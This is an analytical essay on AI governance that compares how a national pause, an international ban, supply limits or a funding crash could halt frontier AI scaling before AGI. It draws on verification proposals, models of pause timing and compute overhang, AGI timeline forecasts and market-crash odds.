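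Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He argued in his earlier essay that safety researchers need powerful models to study. I would call that a stronger point if it were not so awkward for Anthropic to make.

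He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about misbehavior would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are far more informative. The Sanders bill would forbid anyone to modify or fine-tune them during the pause, which would rule out many safety experiments along with the dangerous work. Congress could fix this by exempting research, but companies would then have a reason to label as much work as possible "safety".

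The case for pacing depends on what developers do with the extra time and who sets the pace. Giansiracusa suspects that Amodei wants to continue at full speed. A leading company could benefit from a limit on its rivals' pace, and it would help write the rules. Outside evaluators partly address this objection because they could report a company that broke its commitments, but they couldn't tell whether the agreed pace was slow enough.

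The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with Anthropic's warning but argues that the company understates how hard the technology will be to control. That difficulty weakens the case for pacing if an extra year or two is too little time to solve it. It also weakens the case for a ban, which would have to control the same technology in every country. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers whether to slow only the use of AI to design better AI. Such a limit would leave most other uses alone, but regulators would have to distinguish a coding assistant from a system designing its successor.

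Opponents of both policies say that the US would give up its lead over China and the growth that comes with it. If AI does speed up medicine, every year of delay also means deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The best answer to the argument about China is that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips while companies slow down, which works only if the controls hold and the lead is longer than the delay.

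## Studies of enforcement: whether a ban would hold and what follows when it ends

Most people who study how to enforce a ban on advanced AI want one or want governments to keep the option. That gives them good reason to look for ways a ban could fail, and they have found many.

### Why the proposals target chips

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). It is therefore much easier for a government to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to find every copy afterward. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that all copies are gone.

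Chips are easier to track than ideas or data. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and most computing power is in a few large data centers. A gigawatt site is hard to hide because it needs as much electricity as a city, but better distributed training could let many small sites work as one large one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

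### How inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart start with an inventory, in which inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Newer chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers around the world.

In the next step, each data center would record what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trusted. The data center would pass if the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few to train a large model. Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips might exchange data freely among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for a large training run shared across groups.

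People would have to fill some of the gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support limits on research, including resident auditors, interviews, code reviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Several have worked elsewhere. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and the financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because it lets inspectors demand entry to any site at short notice but nobody has ever used that right.

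Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that verification was probably feasible, given enough political will, but that most methods needed years of development. Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. In the extreme case, rival countries could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, though they would also lose the use of existing models.

A single country could start much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could slow American companies today with almost no preparation, by relying on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties. Companies are easier to inspect than a foreign government that is trying to cheat.

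An American ban wouldn't bind developers in China or elsewhere, but it would slow the Chinese ones, because they learn from American models and methods. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a similar estimate into a mathematical model. The model fits that estimate only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and slows down.

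### A threshold that expires

A limit on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The time until a model needs only a tenth as much compute is:

months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(yearly gain)

The Sanders bill would prohibit training runs above 10^25 operations during its pause. The table shows how soon smaller training runs could match what 10^25 operations produce today. Eight H100s could do about 4 × 10^22 operations in 100 days, at the speed assumed earlier for Colossus 2.

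| Yearly gain from better methods | 10^24 operations are enough | Eight H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 60 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 37 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 29 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 16 months |

The last column matters because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Legal models would also keep improving inside monitored data centers. At a gain of 60-fold a year, it would take about 20 months for a run just under the limit to match the largest run Colossus 2 could do today. Slower rates imply four to six years.

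The range from 3 to 60 is too wide for anyone to set the limit with much confidence. A ban would also change the rate. If it froze experimental compute, as in the earlier illustration, a tenfold gain would take about eight years instead of 25 months. But a cap on individual training runs wouldn't freeze that compute. Labs could keep adding chips and run more small experiments, which are often enough to find new methods, as Barnett's earlier catalogue showed.

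### What governments could lose

*The Closing Window* asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI later will still be able to. Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and sorts these by how easily governments could reverse them. Five look almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, the arrival of much more efficient approaches, the training of dangerous models, the release of dangerous models, and the release of models that can survive without human help. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. The other four are political or technical problems that governments could still fix, such as a refusal to accept inspections.

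Barnett sorted these by judgment and had no way to measure them. The broad division is still convincing, because a government can reverse a decision about inspectors but can't make researchers forget a published method.

Barnett also warns that the point of no return may have no clear sign. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. This uncertainty is a weak argument for an immediate ban, because someone could have made the same argument at almost any time, but it better supports the modest precautions Barnett recommends. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report their models' abilities, and talk to China.

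AI systems already do part of AI research, which is one of the developments he fears. Restrictions on human researchers therefore achieve less, and a model can speed up progress just by running. A ban only on new training would let such models continue this research, so regulators would also have to monitor what companies used them for.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

If factories keep making chips during a pause, companies end it with a compute overhang. Suppose a lab's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, while its largest training run would have grown fivefold a year on the pre-pause trend. To return to that trend, the lab would have to double the share of its compute used for its largest run for each year of the pause.

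Labs have enough compute to do this. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the share at a tenth of research compute. It would need to rise to 14% after a six-month pause, 20% after a year and 80% after three years. So a lab could return to its old trend immediately after any pause shorter than about 3.3 years, although after the longer ones it would have little compute left for experiments.

This assumes that companies keep buying chips they can't use for frontier training. They probably would during a short pause with a known end date. If investors expected a long ban, chip orders would fall and the overhang would be smaller. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees the same problem with any fixed time limit, because developers who are confident that it will expire can spend the time preparing.

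The overhang can include methods as well as chips. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that both could accumulate during a pause and then produce an explosive advance, riskier than steady progress would have been. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware, and after that nobody can govern it. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord has a related worry that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium ends.

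The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown but also takes this danger seriously. It expects idle compute to matter more under an international agreement than under a domestic one, because the international one would last longer. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

### Why early and late pauses differ

A pause delays AGI by less than its own length if labs can catch up afterward. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for a single lab. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to AGI in the sense used here. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

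In the model, the lab's compute doubles every six months, whether or not the lab is training anything. Half of it normally goes to research on more capable models, and the rest serves customers or goes to safety research. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Better models also speed up research, up to tenfold by the end. Gan takes the 18 months and several other important numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and says that these numbers are not estimates.

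After a one-year pause, the lab has four times as much compute. It could follow its old path exactly one year late, using an eighth of its compute for this research instead of half, and spend the rest on safety or customers. Or it could go back to using half and catch up. In that case, Gan's equations give the finishing month T for a pause of d months that starts in month s:

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

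| Pause | Finishing month | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | none |
| 6 months, from the start | 20.4 | 2.4 months |
| 6 months, from month 12 | 22.4 | 4.4 months |
| 12 months, from the start | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 12 months, from month 12 | 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| 36 months, from the start | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause at the start therefore delays the lab by only about five months. After a three-year pause, the lab would do in 3.6 months the work that would otherwise have taken 18. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the one-year pause would cause a delay of nearly seven months, and if compute didn't grow at all, the delay would be the full twelve. Later pauses cause longer delays because the lab has less work left on which to make up time.

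In assessing the effect on safety, Gan counts two kinds of danger. One comes from having a powerful model in use and builds up over time, and the other comes from each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety research reduces both. Gan puts the total chance of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed, with three-quarters of the danger coming in the last three months.

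Pausing early adds little risk, because the lab waits with a fairly weak model, and its researchers can use what they learn to make all later development safer. If the lab pauses for a year at the start, moves the freed compute to safety research and then follows its old path a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. If it pauses near the end instead, it waits with a model that is already dangerous, and little development remains that the new knowledge could make safer.

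That ranking changes if lessons from weak models don't carry over well. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by then, the best time to begin the pause is just after month nine. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Gan also considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because the lab later rushes through the dangerous levels and spends less time at each. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. I wouldn't take much comfort from the first result, because it assumes that a step is no more dangerous when the lab rushes it. People who worry about overhang think rushed steps are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges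 that the result could reverse.

Bostrom prefers to move quickly until a system capable of AGI exists, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He and Gan differ mainly over how much safety researchers can learn from weaker models. Bostrom's pause would come too late to stop scaling before AGI.

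### How supporters of a ban reply

Supporters of a ban have an answer to each of these problems, but every answer makes the ban larger.

Officials can lower the threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a panel of experts that would lower it when broad tests of ability showed that a small training run matched an older, larger one. The panel would need the power to act without new legislation, which the European Commission already has for its own threshold. If methods improved threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds annually to stay equally strict. If they improved 60-fold a year, an annual review would be far too slow. Each reduction would also bring smaller clusters under the law, until inspectors had to monitor universities and small companies.

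Governments can also cap chip production, which would remove the main source of the overhang. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest production quotas, a global register of chips and checks on buyers. This is practical because few factories make the chips, but the governments that host the factories, including Taiwan's and China's, would have to agree and ask some of the world's most valuable companies to shrink. A quota would not affect chips already in use, so the register would have to include them.

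The third reply is to restrict research itself. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits of this kind. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are capable of advancing frontier AI, few enough to monitor. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take 21 years instead of 25 months, or nearly six years instead of seven months at the fastest rate.

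So restricting research could do more than any adjustment to the threshold, if it worked. But Scher calls his figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that they would be caught. He also leaves open how to define the forbidden research. The enforcement methods he lists include search warrants, software that monitors employees' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause could create strong controls and push society in a totalitarian direction, which is a reasonable worry about this proposal at least.

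AI agents complicate the plan further because they are easy to copy and small ones can run on ordinary hardware. But few people would object to officials monitoring everything an agent does, and the most capable agents still need chips that officials could track in a register.

Al Ramiah and colleagues say their system would fail if any of its three parts were missing: controls built into the chips, tracking of chips and their users, and the laws behind both. If they are right, a law that only capped training would be a temporary measure. It could still be worth having if governments used the time to build the rest of the system.

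### How long an international agreement could last

Gan's paper on agreements treats a mutual pause as a bargain that each country keeps only as long as it benefits. Both countries gain from lower risk, but each would gain more by secretly continuing while the other paused. Inspections remove that temptation if they are likely enough to catch a cheat in time for the other country to respond. Inspections also cost money, and no country will spend more on them than it gains from the agreement.

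Chips that accumulate during the pause let a cheating follower catch up faster. At the start, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After one year of the pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither country's models have improved. In Gan's main example, inspections become too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, so the agreement can last about 19 months. It can last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but can't begin if they cost twice as much. If the two countries have equal compute and one is six months behind, an agreement can't begin unless inspections are cheaper than in the main example.

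These dates come from invented values for what each country wants, and Gan says no evidence guides the most important of them. The mechanism is more believable than the dates. It also gives another reason to cap chip production, since the warning time in this model shrinks only because compute keeps growing.

An agreement also needs a way to end. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. He suggests a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development, followed by gradual increases in the compute limit. If officials raised a limit of 10^25 operations tenfold each year, the limit would take almost three years to reach the largest run that Colossus 2 could do today, which would remove most of the sudden jump. Countries could still leave in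 an emergency, and Finke recommends only four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data center that fast.

### Three kinds of stop compared

The table gives estimates of how long each kind of stop would delay the most capable AI anywhere in the world, assuming chips keep accumulating and labs catch up when they can. All the figures except those in the last row follow from Gan's two models.

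| Type of stop | How long the stop could last | Delay to roughly AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month American pause | 6 months | 2–4 months |
| American ban, lifted when China draws level | about 12 months | 5–9 months |
| American ban that is never lifted | no limit | about 30 months |
| US–China pause, as in Gan's examples | 19–32 months | 9–18 months |
| US–China agreement with strong controls | years, possibly decades | years, possibly decades |

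A six-month pause would be shorter than the American lead over China, so China would probably not overtake the United States. The pause would also achieve little, unless it came just before a dangerous step or gave governments time to agree on a longer pause.

In Gan's model, a permanent American ban causes a surprisingly long delay, with the follower finishing around month 48 instead of month 18. Once the follower has caught up, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The model probably overstates the delay, since American researchers could move abroad and other countries would have more reason to invest. The American government would also have to keep the ban in place while China took the lead. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again before that happened, and therefore thinks that domestic pacing can gain at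 most a year or so.

Only an international agreement could plausibly halt frontier AI scaling for many years, but Bostrom sees a danger in a halt that long. A company that pauses alone has to resume when a rival catches up. Under a tightly enforced global ban, no rival would force a restart, so the ban could become permanent by default. He considers that a serious loss because he expects superintelligence to save a great many lives.

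The most detailed plan for such an agreement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, doesn't call for a halt before AGI. It describes American and Chinese action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries reach their agreement in 2029 but let development continue more slowly, and they pause it only once AI matches top human experts in 2035.

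## Forecasts: how halt scenarios compare with continued scaling

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a delay that two governments choose. The AI Futures Project also forecasts that if nobody slows AI down, it will take over the leading companies' programming work within a few years. A funding contraction or a moratorium can stop scaling before AGI only if it comes first, so comparing the scenarios requires estimating when each would happen, and forecasters disagree widely about the timing of both AGI and a halt.

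### Dates for AGI and what they assume

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. That shift came more from a change in how the group modeled AI's contribution to AI research than from new evidence. The group starts from METR's time horizons, guesses the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extrapolates. It then adjusts the trend for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment, staff and energy, and for the speedup from AI systems that help with research.

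By April 2026 the forecast dates had moved part of the way back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR has since measured a shorter doubling time of 3.6 months.

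The group has also tried a method that doesn't rely on time horizons. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That estimate agrees well with his others, but all three inputs are his guesses.

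None of these forecasts covers crashes or bans. The December model and Whitfill's projection from OpenAI's spending plan both let investment growth slow gradually, which is much milder than a collapse. The group had left it unclear whether its dates allowed for government action. It now says they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they aren't evidence that a moratorium won't come first.

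Shane Legg's forecast has the shortest timeline. In September he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that in late November he raised it to 65% before 2028, after two weeks that brought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and new AI-assisted work on quantum gravity. He makes no separate allowance for a crash or a ban, so, read literally, the remaining 35% has to cover both, as well as every technical reason for delay.

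Legg's record is a reason to take him seriously. Around 2000 he predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and his forecast has hardly changed since. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who used a similar method, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and later changed that to 2040. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also recounts two later forecasts. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2050, and a model from Tom Davidson originally gave 2040 but now gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with recent data.

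Demis Hassabis has shortened his AGI timeline much faster. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he put it around 2030, and by October he put it two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The middle of his range moved about four years earlier in ten months. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may not be pure forecasts. He also listed problems that researchers still had to solve, including continuous learning and memory. Like Legg, he gives no separate figure for a funding or regulatory shock.

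Academics have given much later dates, though the best survey is three years old. In 2023, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. For the 2047 date, they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out funding crashes and bans by definition. In December 2025, a combined forecast from several forecasting sites gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Forecasters on those sites have good reason to allow for crashes and bans, because their scores depend on whether AGI arrives.

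### How forecasts of a crash have fared

Forecasts of a crash are hard to check because forecasters define it differently. In January 2026, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a crash "highly likely", partly because OpenAI was raising money at about 40 times its annual revenue. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reports that by December 1 the main index of chip shares had fallen 45% and Oracle 70%. But neither the S&P 500 nor the Nasdaq had closed 20% below its record, the usual definition of a bear market. The Nasdaq-100 came close. It ended November about 17% down, and The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports that the fall reached 20% during the month. So the prediction looks right for chip shares, premature for the whole market and, so far, wrong for spending on data centers.

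Traders did worse, at least on timing. On October 10, four days after the Nasdaq's record, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The price is low partly because the bet pays only if three conditions are met within 90 days of one another. One condition is that the share price of any of several hardware companies, such as Broadcom, falls 50% from its record. Polymarket Explorer's *AI bubble burst by...?* shows a price of 10% for the same deadline, and two related bets that have already resolved "No".

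A private bet comes closer to what matters for scaling, because it depends on the reported revenue of three prominent AI-related companies. In Remmelt and Marcus's *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bets on a crash and gives himself about a one-in-four chance of winning. Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) puts Remmelt's chance at about 4%, and thinks the most likely way for him to lose is something unusual, such as fraud at one of the companies. Both expect AI to develop more gradually than the shortest forecasts suggest. They disagree because Marcus thinks AI products already have customers who will keep paying.

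The research firm Capital Economics' "best guess" in September was that the AI bubble would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026). Realtid's *AI-bubblan kan spricka* (2026) reported that the firm's economist James Reilly expected the S&P 500 to end 2026 at 8,250 and then fall 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027. By late November the index was already more than 10% below its October record, so the fall he predicted may have started early. Kenneth French, a finance professor at Dartmouth, told CBS News that nobody has enough information to judge whether prices are too high or too low.

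A study from Cambridge University and the London Business School offers a rough base rate. It used language models to read 795,964 Economist articles published over 170 years. The warnings in them implied an average 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but the actual frequency was about 5.7%. Unusually intense warnings did usually precede lower returns, however, particularly for technology shares, and the study puts the probability that American shares were in a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%.

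These forecasts all concern prices or revenue, and a crash in either would affect computing power only later and to an uncertain extent. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports a worst-case scenario from Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, in which a bust wipes out $20 trillion of wealth and capital spending plunges, but the recession is mild. Perkins isn't certain that a bust is coming. The investor Ruchir Sharma thinks the damage would be severe but temporary, and that AI would keep advancing after the speculation faded, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026).

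### Forecasts of a pause

On the same day that Polymarket put the chance of a burst bubble at 6%, it put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of October at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The 40% figure is weak evidence about the likelihood of a legal moratorium, because a pause at Anthropic would not bind OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic could end it at any time.

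In mid-2026, the American government took Anthropic's frontier model Fable off the market for a few weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #175* attributes the order to a misunderstanding and describes the precedent as the use of export controls on models, or orders to take them down on 90 minutes' notice. Officials can evidently act much faster than Congress. But this order affected the use of a finished model, and it ended long before it could have changed the growth of training compute.

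A statutory moratorium is very unlikely before January 2029 as long as President Trump opposes it, barring a serious accident. After that, its chances depend on who wins the 2028 election. An international ban also needs China's agreement, so it is less likely than an American one in any given year.

### Whether a shock would matter

Mowshowitz expects a crash to delay AGI very little. The financial records mostly support him if AGI is close. Even without outside money, the hyperscalers could have bought more in the third quarter than they did a year earlier. A collapse in new orders would also take one to two years to affect the supply of computing power. And a crash would be selective. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan told Axios, according to The Week, that investors have begun to distinguish between AI companies and the ways they raise money. The weakest borrowers would then fail first, and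 their chips would pass to other owners.

Kokotajlo is more worried about what happens if AGI doesn't arrive by around 2030, because companies can't keep multiplying their computing power at today's rate for much longer. If they reach the limits of money, chips and electricity without reaching AGI, progress could be slow for a long time. Lifland's December 2025 forecast fits this pattern. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These figures imply that, if nobody has succeeded yet, the chance of success in a given year averages 11% from mid-2027 to mid-2032 and only 3% from then until 2085.

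A crash in 2027 could delay AGI without using up the scaling that money could still buy. If investors came back after three years, companies could resume where they had stopped, with better chips. The crash would end that opportunity only if investors stayed away for as long as the shareholders of Victorian railways did, or if a cheaper kind of AI had taken the companies' customers by then.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise that more scaling leads to AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he used Hassabis's own demanding definition of AGI to argue that it won't arrive this decade. In a lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said that scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance, are observations that have already begun to fail,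 as Moore's law did.

Many researchers share his doubt. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three-quarters of respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in spring 2026 that he was 70 to 80% of the way to calling current models AGI.

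The evidence since then has gone against part of Marcus's case. Time horizons are growing faster than before, and AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus has a stronger case when he says that proving a conjecture is easier than inventing a theory as original as Einstein's. Bigger pretraining runs with the same methods also led to less improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than many people expected. If he is right about the rest, a funding contraction will almost certainly come before AGI, but it won't be what prevents AGI.

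The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes slowing, continued and accelerating progress as all plausible by 2030, and includes investment among the possible bottlenecks. That range fairly describes the uncertainty, but the report commits to none of the positions above and so doesn't help a reader choose between Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo.

### Which comes first

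A simple calculation shows how these disagreements translate into odds. Suppose that a severe shock and AGI each have a constant chance of arriving, and that neither affects the other. If *s* is the yearly rate of shocks and *a* the yearly rate of AGI, the chance that a shock comes first is:

P = s / (s + a)

If a shock and AGI arrive independently at constant annual rates s and a, the chance that the shock comes first is s / (s + a). A 20% chance of a shock each year gives s = −ln(0.8), or 0.22. A 65% chance of AGI in the 13 months before 2028 gives a = 0.97, so the shock comes first 19% of the time. If the median date for AGI is instead six years away, a = ln 2 / 6, or 0.12, and the shock comes first 66% of the time.

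The table adds other dates and shock rates. The 11% column uses the historical frequency of market collapses in the Cambridge and London study, converted from a six-month rate to an annual one, and the 36% column uses the rate that press warnings implied.

| AGI forecast | Shock: 11% a year | Shock: 20% a year | Shock: 36% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% before 2028 (Legg, minimal AGI) | 11% | 19% | 32% |
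| Median 2.5 years away (Hassabis) | 30% | 45% | 62% |
| Median 6 years away | 50% | 66% | 79% |
| Median 20 years away (2023 survey) | 77% | 87% | 93% |

Whether a shock comes before AGI depends more on the date of AGI than on the rate of shocks. Moving from Legg's forecast to the survey's raises the probability in the middle column from 19% to 87%, while more than tripling the yearly chance of a shock raises it in the six-year row only from 50% to 79%. So two people can agree on the yearly chance of a stock market crash and still disagree about whether one will come before AGI.

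Much of the gap comes from how AGI is defined. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If the risk of a shock is 20% a year, the chance of avoiding one during that period is 51% over three years and 26% over six. Since the chance of reaching minimal AGI without a shock is 81%, Legg's views imply a 19% chance of a shock before minimal AGI and a 58 to 79% chance of one before full AGI.

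Most shocks would not halt scaling, so these figures have to be multiplied by the chance that a shock is deep and lasting. If one in five shocks is, the 19% becomes about 4% and the 66% becomes 13%. If half are, the results are 9% and 33%. There are no good data for estimating this chance. The railway and telecom busts are only two cases and differed a lot in depth, so they can't support a probability. The hyperscalers' cash is a reason to assume a fairly low one.

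### What constant rates leave out

Assuming that AGI arrives at a constant rate misrepresents what happens if it is late. At the rate implied by Legg's 65%, AGI would have an 87% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 95% chance by the end of 2029. Legg has not said that, and someone who shares his 65% may think that AGI is decades away if it doesn't arrive soon. If AGI has a 65% chance of arriving in the next 13 months, spread evenly over that period, and otherwise has a median wait of another 20 years, a 20% yearly risk of a shock means that the shock comes first 39% of the time. That is twice the figure under a constant rate. Kokotajlo's window therefore matters a lot even to people with short timelines.

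A method published by Open Philanthropy starts from a judgment of how hard AGI looked at first, then lowers the estimated chance of AGI with each year that researchers try and fail. Applied here, the method would also raise the estimated odds that a funding or regulatory shock comes first with each such year.

A funding contraction takes effect with a delay, so it has to start at least a year before AGI to matter much. That requirement lowers the 19% to 7% but the 66% only to 59%. A moratorium on training has no such delay, but its yearly rate is far from constant, because the politics could change abruptly in January 2029 or on the day of a serious accident.

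Multiplying by the chance of a deep shock, however, makes the estimate too low, because it considers only the first shock, and a deep shock could still follow a shallow one. Counting every deep shock, at a fifth of the total rate, raises the six-year figure from 13% to 28%. The correction is trivial for Legg's forecast, which leaves little time for a second shock.

The largest omission is that AGI and the shock affect each other. Investors fund AI partly because it keeps improving. If progress disappoints, AGI comes later and a crash becomes more likely, so crashes will tend to happen in worlds where AGI was going to be late anyway. A skeptic could then blame a lack of money for halting scaling before AGI, when a technical obstacle had driven investors away.

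### Five scenarios compared

The delays in the table combine the growth model, the supply data and Gan's models of a pause, and all of them are rough.

| Scenario | Trigger | Effect on training compute | Likely delay to AGI | Route to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | Revenue grows and investors stay confident | About 5× a year, later falling toward the growth of chip supply | None | None needed |
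| Funding contraction | Credit dries up or customers switch to cheaper AI | Little change for 1–2 years, then perhaps 1–2× a year | Almost none if AGI is near, otherwise 2–3 years or more | Cheap chips for the survivors, then new investors |
| Supply limits | Too little power, memory or factory capacity | 1.5–2.5× a year from about 2028 | Little before 2029, then one to several years | New factories and power plants, over 4–5 years |
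| National moratorium | An act of Congress, probably after an accident | No frontier training in the US while chips accumulate | 5–9 months if lifted when China catches up, about 30 if not | Repeal, then rapid catching up |
| International ban | An agreement between the US and China | Frozen, or falling if the ban covers chips | 9–18 months with weak controls, possibly decades with strong ones | Planned increases in the limit, or a breakdown |

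The range for a funding contraction is wide because a contraction takes effect only after a delay. A collapse in orders today would barely slow progress for most of the 22 months it should take to reach a 2,000-hour time horizon. If AGI requires as much progress again after that, twofold growth in compute would lengthen the second stretch to 52 months.

Forecasters have published the least about the two scenarios that would do most to stop scaling: a long international ban and a funding contraction after which investors never return. Supply limits are the most likely to happen in some form, but they would only slow scaling.

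### How one cause could set off or offset another

Restrictions on building data centers can lead to a shortage of funding. After the November votes on data centers, Frank Flight of Citadel Securities wrote that some projects would move to friendlier states, but that finding new sites, power and approvals takes time and could materially raise costs. Katie Martin, who quotes him in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, sees this as a problem for anyone who builds with borrowed money. For each year of delay, a company that had borrowed $10 billion at 8.36%, the rate CoreWeave's lenders wanted this autumn, would owe $836 million in interest while its data center had no customers.

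Trouble at one company also spreads easily. Nearly 29% of AI companies' investment deals are in other AI companies, and more than half of the investment they receive comes from other AI companies, according to figures from the Bank for International Settlements that Martin cites.

The trigger could also come from outside AI. American inflation reached 3.8% in figures published on November 25, and The Business Times reports that investors are weighing the chance of another interest-rate rise in December. Sharma thinks the AI bubble could burst if the yield on ten-year American government bonds moves clearly above 5%, because large AI projects would then be harder to finance. The yield was 4.97% when Realtid reported his view. Expensive oil from the war in Iran has contributed to the inflation, so a peace agreement might help AI funding more than a better AI model would.

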